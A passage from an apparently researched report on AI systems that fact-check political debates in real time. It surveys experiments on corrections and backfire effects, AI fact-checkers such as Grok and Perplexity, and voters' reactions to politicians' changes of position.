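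The review also found that backfires tied to people's political outlook appeared almost entirely in subgroups, and that these subgroups differed between studies. In one study they were Republicans with a strong interest in politics, and in another they were politically knowledgeable supporters of Sarah Palin. If corrections have no effect and a researcher tests ten independent subgroups, each with a 2.5 percent chance of falsely showing a backfire, the chance of finding at least one is about 22 percent (1 − 0.975¹⁰).

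In *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability*, Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2022) tested the measurement explanation directly. In two experiments, with 388 and 532 people, participants rated 21 false statements and rated them again three weeks later. The statements ranged from a claim about the gender pay gap to one that Marmite, the British yeast spread, is made of meat. Only half the participants saw corrections, so the other half's ratings showed how much answers drift without correction.

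No statement backfired more often with a correction than without one. Statements seemed to backfire most when people answered them least consistently, with correlations of −0.61 and −0.73 between reliability and the backfire rate. The importance people gave a statement made no difference, although it should have under the original theory. The participants were ordinary online volunteers, so the result may not hold for committed conspiracy theorists.

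More recent work supports the same conclusion on much more divisive subjects. Lavigne, Fogarty and colleagues used nationally representative American data from around the 2020 and 2022 elections and found that even Donald Trump's supporters changed their views about claims of election fraud after seeing fact checks. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) reviewed earlier research before testing their own AI fact-checkers. They described backfire effects as uncommon and cited evidence that fact checks influence people who distrust fact-checkers. Some people may still become more convinced of a false claim after a correction, which an average can hide, but fear of the backfire effect is not a good reason for an operator to withhold a correct verdict.

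### Why false beliefs last anyway

Many false beliefs survive correction, which is hard to explain if corrections work. In a 2015 poll that Nyhan cites, 42 percent of Americans still believed that US troops had found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, twelve years after the invasion. Some people may give such answers to show support for their side rather than because they believe them, but Nyhan thinks this explains little, because paying people for correct answers reduces the best-known false beliefs only modestly.

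His main explanation is that corrections usually don't reach the people who need them. In the weeks before the 2016 election, fewer than half of the Americans who visited an untrustworthy website also visited a major fact-checking site. Of those who read an untrustworthy article that fact-checkers had examined, only 3 percent read the fact check.

A live auditor has an advantage over a fact-checking website because its verdicts appear on the debate screen, where they reach people who have just heard the claim, including those who would never have looked it up. This is probably the best argument for auditing in real time. But it depends on viewers watching a broadcast that shows the verdicts, and Pruitt's firmest supporters could switch to a channel that doesn't.

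Corrections also compete with politicians who keep repeating the claim. In April 2011, Barack Obama released his full birth certificate, which was about as conclusive as a correction could be. The share of Americans who believed he was born in the United States rose at once but was back at its old level by 2012. Nyhan concludes that discouraging leaders from making false claims would do more good than improving the corrections. An auditor that appeared whenever Pruitt repeated a claim could at least repeat the correction each time.

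### Belief, opinion and vote

A correction can change what people believe about a claim, what they think of the politician who made it, and how they vote. Results differ greatly across these three outcomes.

In *Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously*, Nyhan, Porter and colleagues report two experiments they ran during the 2016 presidential campaign. One used Trump's speech to the Republican convention, which described a country overrun by crime. On September 30, about 4,200 people in two samples read either an article on bird-watching or a news story about the speech. Some versions of the story added FBI figures showing that violent crime had fallen steeply since the early 1990s.

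In the smaller sample, recruited by the polling firm Morning Consult, Trump supporters who read the story without the figures averaged 4.17 on a five-point scale of how much they thought crime had risen. Those who saw the figures averaged 3.31. Two other versions included a reply from Trump's campaign chairman, Paul Manafort, who rejected the statistics and in one version also attacked the FBI. The averages for those versions were 3.62 and 3.65, so his reply may have undone roughly a third of the correction, and the rest remained. If an AI contradicts a candidate, the campaign will presumably attack the AI in much the same way.

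None of the versions significantly changed what Trump's supporters or opponents thought of him.

The fact check in this experiment corrected an impression more than a specific statement. Trump spoke of an epidemic of violence but did not say outright in the speech that crime had risen, although he did at other times. Human fact-checkers often address what listeners are likely to infer, but an AI auditor that works from the transcript might find no claim to check.

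The other experiment is closer to live auditing. Nyhan and colleagues asked people to watch the first debate between Trump and Hillary Clinton and surveyed them as soon as it ended. Everyone read Trump's remark that thousands of jobs were leaving Michigan and Ohio, and half also read that unemployment had fallen in both states. The correction moved Trump supporters by 0.54 points on a five-point scale and Clinton supporters by 0.34.

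Five days later, the Trump supporters who had seen it were slightly less likely to think that he had won the debate. Their support for him at the ballot box was 1 percentage point lower, with a margin of error of about 6 points. That rules out a collapse in support, but an experiment of this size couldn't detect a loss of two or three points, which would decide many close elections.

Other studies of Trump found similar results. MIT News describes a survey of 3,042 Americans in the fall of 2015 that presented four true and four false statements he had made. The corrections changed beliefs about the statements but not support for him.

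The even balance of true and false statements may have protected him. *Does truth matter to voters* (Aird, Ecker and colleagues, 2018) tested this in Australia with 370 people and two party leaders, Malcolm Turnbull on the right and Bill Shorten on the left. Some participants saw fact checks of four false and four true statements by one of the leaders, while others saw four false and only one true. Belief in the false statements fell sharply in both groups, to about the same low level whichever side the leader was on.

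Support for the leader, measured by combining feelings, voting intention and perceived accuracy, fell only in the group that saw mostly false statements. It fell both among people who favored the leader's party and among those who didn't. Participants answered minutes after reading the fact checks, so the experiment doesn't show whether the drop would have lasted until an election.

Americans responded much less than Australians. *They Might Be a Liar But They're My Liar* (Swire-Thompson, 2019) reports the same kind of test with Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders. Feelings toward them declined when false statements greatly outnumbered true ones, but the effect was extremely small. Aird and colleagues, who had seen the results before publication, put it at a fall from 0.45 to 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most people had already made up their minds about Trump and Sanders, and the Australian politicians,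 Turnbull and Shorten, were both rather unpopular, so the difference could come from the politicians as much as from the countries.

These experiments matter for an auditor because its operator chooses the mix of supported and disputed claims that viewers see. In the 2024 presidential debate, LiveFC labeled about half of Joe Biden's claims supported and half disputed. A broadcaster that showed every label would give viewers an almost even mix, which left support unchanged in the experiments. A broadcaster that showed only the disputed claims, because they make better television, would be closer to the Australian condition that reduced support for the leaders, even though every label it showed came from the same software.

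The largest of these studies, *Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections and Misinformation* (Coppock, Gross and colleagues, 2023), reports eight experiments with 17,681 participants in the last two months of the 2020 American campaign. The experiments used 21 false claims then in circulation and PolitiFact's checks of them. Seeing a false claim raised belief in it by 4.3 points on a 100-point scale, and adding the fact check lowered belief by 10.5 points. Effects on opinion were small, with ratings of the politicians and groups involved moving by less than a quarter of a point out of 100.

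Corrections moved both parties' supporters toward the truth. When the false claim suited Democrats, Democrats moved further than Republicans, the reverse of what one would expect if people mainly resisted unwelcome facts. Coppock and colleagues suggest that Democrats trust PolitiFact more, and that Republicans had already encountered more of the false claims that suited their side, which would make those beliefs harder to change.

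An operator can expect accurate verdicts to make viewers better informed about the claims without much changing whom they like. Whether that is disappointing depends on the auditor's purpose. A voter may know that a candidate exaggerates and still reasonably prefer the candidate's policies.

### How long a correction lasts

When Coppock and colleagues first surveyed their participants, people who had seen a false claim and its fact check were about 6 points less inclined to believe the claim than people who had seen neither. When they contacted the participants again a week later, about two thirds of that difference remained. For the six claims they followed for longer, half of the original difference remained after more than two weeks.

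Coppock and colleagues describe two studies by Porter, Wood and others, one in three countries and one in ten, in which roughly 40 percent of the effect of corrections remained after two weeks. The most pessimistic result comes from *The ephemeral effects of fact-checks on COVID-19 misperceptions*, for which Carey, Guess and colleagues ran experiments in the United States, Great Britain and Canada. According to Coppock and colleagues, the effects in that study did not persist in the US or Britain, though it covered fewer claims.

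The effect of a correction from a debate a month before the election may therefore have mostly worn off by polling day, unless someone repeats the correction. Human fact-checkers seldom have time to publish the same check again. Software can republish it at almost no cost each time a politician repeats the claim, which can happen often.

### Speed and format

The speed of a correction seems to matter less for belief than one might expect. The fact check of Trump's convention speech reached people about ten weeks after the speech and the one on jobs reached them the same night, but both made beliefs more accurate. In the 2020 experiments, the false claims were on average 13 days old. The main benefit of a live verdict is probably that it reaches the right audience, so an operator may lose little by taking a few more minutes to get a verdict right, as long as the audience is still there.

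None of these experiments showed a verdict while the politician was still talking. Participants read at their own pace, with no one speaking over the text. The corrections averaged 60 words in the 2022 experiments and ranged from 41 to 69 words in the Australian ones. At a normal reading speed of about 240 words a minute, 60 words take about 15 seconds to read. Duke's Squash kept its summaries on screen for 15 seconds, but its viewers were also trying to follow a debate.

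Coppock and colleagues found that fact checks worked better on some groups of people than on others, possibly because some groups spent longer reading them. A caption that viewers only half read could therefore have a much smaller effect than the fact checks in the experiments.

A short label is still better than nothing. The 2020 review by Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer cites experiments in which tagging a statement as false without giving a reason substantially reduced belief in it. He et al. cite other experiments in which an explanation made the correction more effective. A broadcaster could put the label on screen and the reasons on a page that viewers can open afterwards.

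The label should also repeat the claim. Fact-checkers used to worry that repeating a falsehood would make it more familiar and therefore more believable. That idea goes back to an unpublished experiment with a leaflet on flu vaccine, and an attempt to replicate it failed. The review cites an analysis of ten studies in which repeating the falsehood made no significant difference, and other studies, outside that analysis, in which stating it just before the correction helped. Squash's viewers had to guess whose statement was "False". These findings suggest that the caption could fix this by naming the speaker and quoting the claim.

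In at least one experiment (Wintersieck 2017), a fact check confirming that a candidate had spoken accurately in a debate raised participants' opinion of the candidate's performance. A better opinion of a performance doesn't necessarily lead to a vote, however. The participants were students, and the race was for a statewide office. Voters usually know less about candidates for governor than about candidates for president, so a verdict may do more to change what they think of someone like Pruitt.

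### Missed falsehoods and mislabeled truths

An auditor also affects belief in claims that it doesn't label. When some false statements carry a warning, people may take the lack of one on others as a sign that they are true. Researchers call this the implied-truth effect. He et al. cite it as a reason why a fact-checking system's coverage matters as well as its accuracy.

Suppose a debate contains ten false claims and the auditor flags one. If the flag lowers belief in that claim by 10.5 points, the average from 2020, then a rise of only 1.2 points in belief in each of the other nine claims would cancel the benefit (10.5 / 9 ≈ 1.2). If the auditor flagged five of the ten, belief in the others would have to rise by 10.5 points each to do so. Squash, which rarely found a match, would have been in the first situation. The danger should be smaller if the screen clearly shows which claims the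 auditor has checked and which it hasn't.

Wrong flags do more direct harm. He and colleagues cite studies in which mistaken warnings reduced trust in accurate content, which researchers call the tainted-truth effect. People who defer to correct verdicts will also defer to wrong ones, so the finding that corrections work also implies that mistaken ones can mislead. In the invented debate used earlier to illustrate a strict threshold, the auditor marked 36 false claims and 30 true ones "not supported". If viewers responded equally to both, the auditor would lower belief in almost as many true claims as false ones.

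A broader worry is that a stream of corrections makes people doubt everything. The experiment on Trump's convention speech offers some evidence of this, but only among his supporters. Those who read the FBI figures accepted that crime had risen less than they had thought, yet they rated the news story as less accurate and less fair than supporters who read it without the figures. In the Morning Consult sample, they also had less faith in federal crime statistics, averaging 2.7 rather than 3.0 on a four-point scale. Clinton supporters thought better of the story when it included the correction. If that loss of trust builds up, each correction could make the next one a little less effective with the people it contradicts.

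Testing for general skepticism requires a measure of belief in true claims too. The usual one is discernment:

discernment = average belief in true claims − average belief in false claims

Suppose an auditor lowers viewers' belief in false claims from 60 to 50 points and their belief in true claims from 70 to 60. This would look like a success in a study that measured only belief in false claims. But discernment, the gap between the two, is still 10 points, so viewers have become warier without getting better at telling true claims from false ones. The 2020 campaign experiments measured belief only in false claims, so they can't rule this out.

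In the Australian experiment, fact checks that confirmed true statements raised belief in them, for politicians of both sides. This suggests that an auditor that displays "supported" as well as "disputed" should spread less indiscriminate doubt. But showing more confirmations would also bring the display closer to the even balance of confirmations and corrections that left the leaders' support unchanged. An operator who wants to reduce support for dishonest politicians therefore has a motive to leave confirmations out.

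### What carries over to inconsistency flags

Nearly all of these studies tested corrections of false statements about the world, such as how much crime there was or what a tax cut had done. A consistency audit sometimes corrects a false statement too, as when the auditor answers Pruitt's "always" with her 2023 radio interview. In such cases, the findings on belief should apply fairly directly. Many of her supporters will probably accept that she once said otherwise, few will become surer that she never did, and much of the effect will fade unless someone reminds them.

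They apply less well if she leaves out "always", because viewers then hold no false belief for the auditor to correct. Viewers learn something about Pruitt's record but still have to decide what to make of it.

An "inconsistent" label could also mislead viewers. Suppose Pruitt used to say that small hospitals were as safe as large ones, but after reading the evidence now says, correctly, that some operations are safer in large hospitals. An auditor would be right to call the two statements inconsistent. But viewers who take "inconsistent" to mean "false" would trust her less on the true statement, much as they do when a fact-checker wrongly labels a true statement false. The display could avoid this by dating both statements and showing which one the evidence supports, where this is known.

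The effects of missed cases probably apply to consistency audits too. If the auditor flags three reversals by Pruitt and none by her opponent, viewers may conclude that the opponent has been consistent, when the auditor could just have had fewer of the opponent's past statements to check.

The weak effects of fact checks on opinion and voting are the least safe findings to apply to consistency audits. Supporters can put a wrong statistic down to an honest mistake, but a reversal just before an election is harder to explain that way. Stephan Lewandowsky, a psychologist who worked on the American and Australian studies, suggested in a University of Bristol announcement that seeming inaccurate may hurt a politician less than seeming inauthentic. He offered this as a possible explanation for why the corrections had done so little harm, but the studies didn't test it. If he is right, a flag for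 inconsistency could hurt a politician more than a fact check does, even when everything the politician said was true.

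## How people respond to verdicts from an AI

People wrote the corrections in nearly all the experiments on backfiring, but viewers might dismiss a verdict from an AI or defer to it too readily. Recent experiments suggest that AI verdicts change minds about as much as professional fact checks do, and that people often follow wrong verdicts. How much good an auditor does therefore depends heavily on how often it is right.

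### Two experiments with partisan chatbots

He and colleagues tested AI fact-checkers in two experiments with 705 American adults. They built two chatbots on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. One searched only left-leaning news sites and was told to express left-leaning principles, and the other did the same for the right. Each had to open with a verdict of "True", "False" or "Unverifiable", explain it in under 300 words and cite at least three sources. Where possible, it also had to cite a fact-checking source such as Snopes.

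In the first experiment, 412 people rated their trust in eight recent political headlines on a five-point scale. Half the headlines were true, and half favored one party and half the other. Participants then asked one bot about four headlines and the other bot about the remaining four, and rated each headline again after at least one exchange. Nobody told them which way the bots leaned, but most worked it out. They saw only examples of the outlets each bot used, such as the Guardian and Mother Jones for one and Fox News and Breitbart for the other.

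In the second experiment, 293 people picked one of the bots and used it for all eight headlines. The average changes in trust were similar in both experiments, except when the bot called a true headline unverifiable:

| Headline and verdict | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| True, called true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True, called false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True, called unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
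| False, called false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False, called true | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False, called unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

The bots' politics made little difference. In the first experiment, trust in true headlines rose only negligibly more when the bot was on the participant's own side. The one notable exception was that trust in true headlines politically distant from the participant rose less when the bot also seemed distant than when it seemed more moderate. An auditor could face this problem when it confirms a claim by Joan Pruitt's opponent and Pruitt's supporters think the auditor leans toward the opponent's side. For false headlines, the bot's perceived leaning made no detectable difference.

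He and colleagues suggest that people tend to see AI as objective. Another possible reason is that the bots differed more in their sources and tone than in their verdicts. The left-leaning bot labeled 88 to 91 percent of headlines correctly and the right-leaning one 80 to 91 percent, depending on the experiment and on whether the headlines were true. People might be more resistant to a bot that called one party's true claims false.

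The experiments probably show AI verdicts at their most persuasive. Participants rated the same headlines twice in about 20 minutes, with a fact check in between, so some may have changed their answers because they thought the researchers expected it. They could also question the bot for as long as they liked, which a viewer can't do with a caption during a debate. They gave their second rating right after the fact check, so the results don't show how long the effect lasts.

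### When the verdict is wrong

When bots called a true headline false, people's trust in it fell by about as much as it rose when the bots called it true. The bots gave reasons and sources for their wrong verdicts too, but these evidently didn't protect people from being misled.

Participants were more resistant when a bot called a false headline true. Their trust in the headline rose, but by only a third to a little over half as much as it fell when a bot correctly called a false headline false. They may have had their own reasons to doubt these headlines. The figures for wrong verdicts are less certain because the bots made few errors and may have made them on unusually confusing headlines.

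The first experiment's figures allow a rough estimate of how much accuracy matters. Suppose half of the claims are true, which is close to the mix on X, where Wack and Warren found that Grok judged true 51.4 percent of the queried posts it called either true or false. Suppose also that the auditor always answers "true" or "false" and is right with probability p on both kinds of claim. The average changes in trust are then:

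true claims: 0.93p − 0.96(1 − p)

false claims: −0.78p + 0.45(1 − p)

Subtracting the second from the first gives the gain in discernment, measured here by trust instead of belief:

gain = 1.71p − 1.41(1 − p)

| Auditor's accuracy | Trust in true claims | Trust in false claims | Gain in discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | +0.93 | −0.78 | 1.71 |
| 90% | +0.74 | −0.66 | 1.40 |
| 70% | +0.36 | −0.41 | 0.77 |
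| 50% | −0.02 | −0.17 | 0.15 |

When accuracy falls from 90 to 70 percent, the auditor loses almost half its benefit. Below about 45 percent, it makes people worse at telling true claims from false ones. The calculation assumes that people would trust a bad auditor as much as He and colleagues' participants trusted a good one. They might learn to ignore it, but only if they noticed its errors, and people who could easily spot the errors would need an auditor less.

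The averages also don't show the harm to individual politicians. If a debate contains 60 true claims, an auditor with 90 percent accuracy will call about six of them false. Viewers would be better informed overall, but their trust in each of those six claims would fall by almost a point, and Pruitt could have made all six.

In four experiments with 3,996 Americans, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found that chatbots could substantially raise belief in conspiracy theories as well as lower it, with no consistent advantage for the truth (*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*). Participants discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot instructed to argue either for or against it. People whose chatbot promoted the conspiracy rated the chatbot as more informative and came away trusting AI more.

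The same study found that operators could make a model much worse at promoting conspiracies simply by telling it to use only accurate information, and that GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them. Later corrections also reversed the damage. But these safeguards address deliberate deception, and an auditor that misreads a hospital register by mistake would still give a wrong verdict.

A consistency audit may have an advantage here, because the evidence for an inconsistency is often short enough to show. If Pruitt's 2023 radio quote appears beside her debate claim, viewers can judge for themselves whether the two conflict. It is uncertain whether they would, since participants in the study by He and colleagues could also look at the bots' sources.

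### Why an older ChatGPT did not help

An earlier experiment by researchers who later worked on the PolitiFact comparison seems to contradict these results. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2024), DeVerna, Yan and colleagues showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. They asked some participants whether they believed each headline and others whether they would share it. Within each group, some saw no fact checks, some saw ChatGPT's under every headline, some could click to see ChatGPT's, and some saw fact checks written by people.

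Discernment here is based on the percentages of true and false headlines that people believed. It was 4.5 points lower among people who had to see ChatGPT's fact checks than among those who saw none, a difference that could be due to chance. The human fact checks raised discernment by 18 points.

The ChatGPT fact checks came from version 3.5, which had no web search. It called 18 of the 20 false headlines false and was unsure about the other two. It did far worse on the 20 true headlines. It called three true and four false, and was unsure about 13. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reanalyzes the data, counts every "unsure" as an error and puts ChatGPT's accuracy at 52 percent. DeVerna and colleagues note that the true headlines were more recent, so the model was less likely to have been trained on them.

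This pattern of errors explains much of the result, because almost all the benefit of the human fact checks came from true headlines. The human checks raised belief in true headlines by about 16 points and barely changed belief in false ones. ChatGPT confirmed only three true headlines, so it had little chance to produce the same benefit. The paper does not report a significant drop in belief from ChatGPT's many correct "false" verdicts.

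People followed ChatGPT when it was wrong. Belief in the four true headlines it labeled false was about 13 points lower than among people who saw no fact checks. Belief in the two false headlines it gave uncertain verdicts on was 9 points higher. One benefit was that people were 11 points more willing to share true headlines that ChatGPT had confirmed.

Because of its errors and hedging, ChatGPT 3.5's verdicts would have improved discernment far less than those of a more accurate system. This can be roughly estimated by applying the changes in trust that He and colleagues measured to ChatGPT's mix of verdicts. On the first experiment's figures, discernment would rise by 0.29 points, compared with 1.40 for an auditor that is right 90 percent of the time. On the second experiment's figures, it would rise by 0.91 points, compared with 1.62. The two estimates differ so much because of how people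 responded to "Unverifiable".

He and colleagues also point out that their own headlines were all recent, and that their participants talked to a live chatbot while DeVerna and colleagues' participants saw finished text. The human fact checks in the older study also had the advantage of being blunt. Each began with a sentence such as "The above claim is True" and went on to say whether the publisher was trustworthy. DeVerna and colleagues tested these fact checks from March to June 2024, whereas the rest of the experiment dates from March 2023, and they didn't tell participants that people had written them. The 18-point gain therefore shows the value of clear and accurate fact checks more than any preference for human ones.

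When people could choose whether to see ChatGPT's fact checks, those who looked were 29 percentage points more likely than those who didn't to believe headlines that ChatGPT had correctly called false. This doesn't show that the fact checks caused the belief, since some people may have clicked to confirm what they already thought and then ignored the answer. An AI auditor that shows verdicts only to people who click may therefore do less good than one that shows them to everyone.

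### What people make of "unverifiable"

An auditor should sometimes decline to give a verdict, but people don't always treat the lack of a verdict as neutral. In DeVerna and colleagues' experiment, ChatGPT's uncertainty raised belief in false headlines. In He and colleagues' experiments, an "Unverifiable" label lowered trust in false headlines, and in the first of these experiments it also lowered trust in true ones. Some of these changes were too small or rested on too few cases to be reliable.

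The wording may explain part of the difference. ChatGPT's uncertain answers often contained phrases such as "It is possible that", which can sound like partial agreement. "Unverifiable" may suggest to some people that the speaker made something up.

The two-threshold auditor described earlier labeled a claim "unverifiable" when the evidence was mixed, and in the invented debate it gave that label to 24 of the 60 true claims. If viewers responded as in the first experiment, their trust in each of those claims would fall by 0.63 points, about two thirds of the drop if the auditor had called it false. If they responded as in the second, their trust would rise slightly.

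Withholding a verdict still seems better than guessing, but an operator should test the label shown in its place on viewers before a debate. "We have not found enough evidence either way" might do less harm than "unverifiable", since it describes the auditor's search and doesn't imply a fault in the claim.

### Grok and Perplexity on X

Many people already ask an AI for verdicts in public. On X, a user can tag Grok or Perplexity under a post and ask whether the post is true. In early 2026, Wack and Warren found that the median wait for Grok's answer was 59 seconds.

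The main study of these requests is *@Grok Is This True?* by Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026). The number of requests differs between versions. The first version had almost 1.4 million, according to the news site Indicator, and the February 2026 version had 1,671,841. The latest version, from September 2026, has two more authors and a new title, *Fact-checking using AI*. Wack and Warren cite its count of 1,555,275 requests in English between February and September 2025, and its finding that people who asked Grok leaned Republican, while those who asked Perplexity leaned Democratic.

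For the September version, three professional fact-checkers rated 188 posts. Grok-3's verdicts matched a fact-checker's 57.9 percent of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3 percent of the time. In the February version, which used 100 posts, Grok's verdicts matched the fact-checkers' on 54.5 percent of ratings and Perplexity's on 57.7 percent. Both rates were significantly below the 64.0 percent agreement among the fact-checkers. Versions of Grok that the researchers accessed through its programming interface did better than the public bot.

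Grok-3 agreed with professional fact-checkers on 57.9 percent of posts, very close to the rate at which the fact-checkers agreed with each other. But the fact-checkers disagreed with each other on about two posts in five, and a confident verdict on one of those posts, whether from a person or a machine, hides a real dispute. The 57.9 percent figure also doesn't measure Grok's accuracy, since on some posts Grok may have been right and the fact-checker wrong.

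A comparison with Community Notes, X's system for corrections that users write and rate, gives more reason for caution. *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (Glauser, 2026) reports from the first version of the study that the bots rated as true between 21 and 28 percent of the posts that Community Notes had deemed misleading. The notes can be wrong too, but people who trust the bots could be misled by many of these verdicts.

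The February version also includes an experiment with 1,592 Americans. Seeing the bots' fact checks made participants' beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact checks do in other studies. When Renault and colleagues told participants which bot had written a fact check, responses to Grok divided along party lines, but responses to Perplexity didn't. An auditor's name can therefore affect whom it persuades, even when its text stays the same. The split is likely due to Grok's association with Elon Musk, since people with strong views about him may extend them to the bot.

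Users often get little evidence with a bot's verdict. Wack and Warren found that only about 30 percent of Grok's answers linked to a source or named one. Another 60 percent referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest gave no evidence. An operator could easily do better by requiring a named source for every verdict, but the wrong verdicts in He and colleagues' experiments show that naming a source isn't enough.

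The bots may also be replacing other checks. In a working paper described by Indicator, Zhou and Hou projected how active Community Notes would have been without Grok. In the three months after Grok's launch, people requested, wrote and rated fewer notes than projected. Other changes on X at the time could have contributed. But if people do turn to a bot instead of each other, fewer will be there to correct its mistakes.

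### When voters choose their own auditor

Most people in He and colleagues' second experiment chose the bot that matched their politics. Among liberals, 88.8 percent chose the left-leaning bot, as did 75.4 percent of moderates, while 64.2 percent of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. More than a third of conservatives chose the left-leaning bot, so party loyalty wasn't the only consideration. Some may have preferred its news sources.

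Choosing a bot with a matching political lean did little harm in the experiment, because both bots were usually right and had to consult fact-checkers where they could. The right-leaning bot gave its users somewhat more wrong verdicts on true headlines. After using the bots, conservatives also trusted true headlines from Reuters and the Associated Press a little less than liberals did, even when the bot had correctly confirmed them, though the two groups had not differed significantly beforehand.

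Auditors without a shared set of fact-checkers could disagree more. In the February version of their study, Renault and colleagues compared posts that both Grok and Perplexity had rated. The bots agreed on 52.6 percent of the posts, and on 13.6 percent one rated the post true and the other rated it false. Wack and Warren later used a Perplexity model to rate a sample of posts that Grok had rated true or false. When the model could reach a conclusion, it agreed with 84 percent of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80 percent of its "false" ones.

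If Pruitt's supporters ask one bot and her opponents ask another, the two camps will sometimes get opposite answers about the same claim, and each would probably move toward the answer it received. Two bots that make different errors could therefore increase disagreement about facts, even if each made its users better informed on average.

People could also reject an auditor because someone tells them it is biased. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested this with 2,144 Americans who held economic views that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each participant had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT, which tried to persuade them of the economists' view while remaining truthful. Before the conversation, some read that ChatGPT's training data favored sources on the opposing party's side.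 The strongest version of this warning also showed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party, either Donald Trump or Nancy Pelosi.

Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strongest warning, it fell by 0.86 points, so the warning reduced ChatGPT's effect by 28 percent. The share of people who completely reversed their view dropped from 34 to 22 percent. People who saw the strongest warning wrote more and argued more, although the researchers had expected that they might stop paying attention. They were also less willing to use AI to challenge their opinions again.

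The warning worked on both Democrats and Republicans, with no significant difference between them. He and colleagues found instead that a bot's leaning hardly mattered, but their participants had to infer it from a list of news outlets. DiGiuseppe and Robison told people outright that the bot was biased against their party, then had it challenge a belief they already held. A politician's attack on an auditor would be much more like DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment.

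ChatGPT had the same instructions in every group, so the warning made its arguments less persuasive without making them less accurate. A campaign could therefore reduce an honest auditor's influence by calling it partisan, although a single attack would probably leave most of that influence intact. Warnings might also be useful if they made people more skeptical of an auditor's errors. The experiment can't show whether they do, because ChatGPT always argued for the economists' view.

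## How voters and politicians respond to exposed inconsistency

In experiments, politicians usually lose some support when voters learn they have changed position, but the loss can shrink or disappear when voters like the new position or hear a reason for it. There is less evidence on how politicians respond. Those who face fact checks seem to make fewer false statements, partly because they say less and partly because they make more claims that nobody can check.

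### What a change of position costs

Robison (2016), in *The Role of Elite Accounts in Mitigating the Negative Effects of Repositioning*, reviews experiments in which people read about politicians who differed only in whether they had switched sides on an issue. In most of them, people rated the switchers significantly worse. Voters who preferred the old position objected most, but even those who preferred the new one tended to rate the switcher lower. One explanation, which Robison takes partly from the political scientists Michael Tomz and Robert Van Houweling, is that people use consistency as a clue to whether they can trust a politician in future.

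Robison also ran two experiments. In the first, 1,550 American adults read about an unnamed candidate's views on the Dream Act, an immigration bill, and rated the candidate for warmth and for traits such as honesty. A candidate who had switched sides in the past two years scored 0.30 standard deviations lower than one who hadn't. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a drop of that size would move a candidate from the 50th percentile to about the 38th.

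In the second study, 1,078 people read about a fictional member of Congress. Some read nothing about changes of position. Others read that critics had accused the member of breaking a commitment on a patent bill, and that PolitiFact had investigated. When PolitiFact confirmed the charge and the member gave no explanation, the member's ratings were 0.40 standard deviations lower than with no accusation. When PolitiFact cleared the member completely, ratings were still 0.28 standard deviations lower.

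A false accusation did about 70 percent as much damage as a true one, even though everyone who read it also read that it was false. Some of the damage may come from simply mentioning a dispute. Still, an operator who publishes a wrong flag and withdraws it an hour later probably can't undo the damage. This strengthens the case for having an editor check flags before they appear.

The age of the change matters too. *When is Changing Policy Positions Costly for Politicians?* (Doherty, Dowling and Miller, 2016) described a fictional state representative who had changed sides on abortion either the year before or 20 years before. The older change did him less harm. If Pruitt's radio interview dated from 2003 instead of 2023, many voters would care less about it. Human reporters tend to remember recent reversals, but software can find a 20-year-old one just as easily, so an auditor should show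 the date at least as prominently as the conflict.

Voters also judge politicians more harshly for changing position frequently, according to *The Way She Moves*, an experiment with 6,957 people in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium. On most measures, participants were no harsher on women than on men. An auditor that logged every small shift in wording as a reversal could make nearly any politician with a long record appear to change position frequently.

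Most of these politicians were invented, and voters may react differently to someone they already have strong feelings about. According to the University of Maryland, the political scientist Sarah Croco and two colleagues argued that Donald Trump's reversal of a decision to pull American troops out of Syria changed nobody's opinion of him. But Evers, Fisher and Schaaf, in *An Experiment on Political Polarization and Audience Costs*, found that Republicans and Democrats punished Trump equally for making a threat abroad and then backing down. They ran their experiment between the 2016 election and the inauguration, before people had seen Trump govern, which may explain part of the difference. For someone like Pruitt, whom most voters hardly know, the experiments with invented politicians are probably the better guide.

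### When voters prefer the new position

Croco's earlier work on the Iraq war suggests that voters may care more about a politician's current position than about how the politician reached it. Robison groups this work with studies by Doherty and colleagues and by Tomz and Van Houweling, and concludes from all three that voters would hardly punish a politician for moving to a position that most of them strongly support on an issue they care about.

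The second experiment by Doherty and colleagues covered abortion, the Social Security retirement age, nuclear power plants and sending ground troops to fight the Islamic State. On all four issues, people gave higher ratings to a politician who had moved to their side than to one who had stayed on the other side. The difference was clear for abortion and ground troops, borderline for nuclear power, and small enough for Social Security that it could be due to chance.

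One might expect a politician to gain by moving to any position with majority support. Doherty and colleagues found instead that a change may cost support overall unless a supermajority backs the new position. Some simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose that a switch gains Pruitt 1 point with each voter who prefers the new position, loses her 1 point with each voter who prefers the old one, and costs her another 0.4 points with everybody for being inconsistent. If a share *s* of voters prefers the new position, the average change in her rating is:

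change = s − (1 − s) − 0.4 = 2s − 1.4

With 60 percent of voters on the new side, the politician loses 0.2 points on average. She breaks even only at 70 percent. If a good explanation halved the penalty for inconsistency, she would break even at 60 percent.

The effect of switching positions also depends on how strongly voters feel. On abortion, Doherty and colleagues estimated that a switch would lower a politician's rating by 0.229 units on their scale if the public was evenly divided. If 40 percent strongly supported the new position, 40 percent opposed it only somewhat and the rest didn't care, the estimated drop was practically zero. People with no opinion on the issue make the drop larger, since they gain nothing from the new position and may still dislike the inconsistency.

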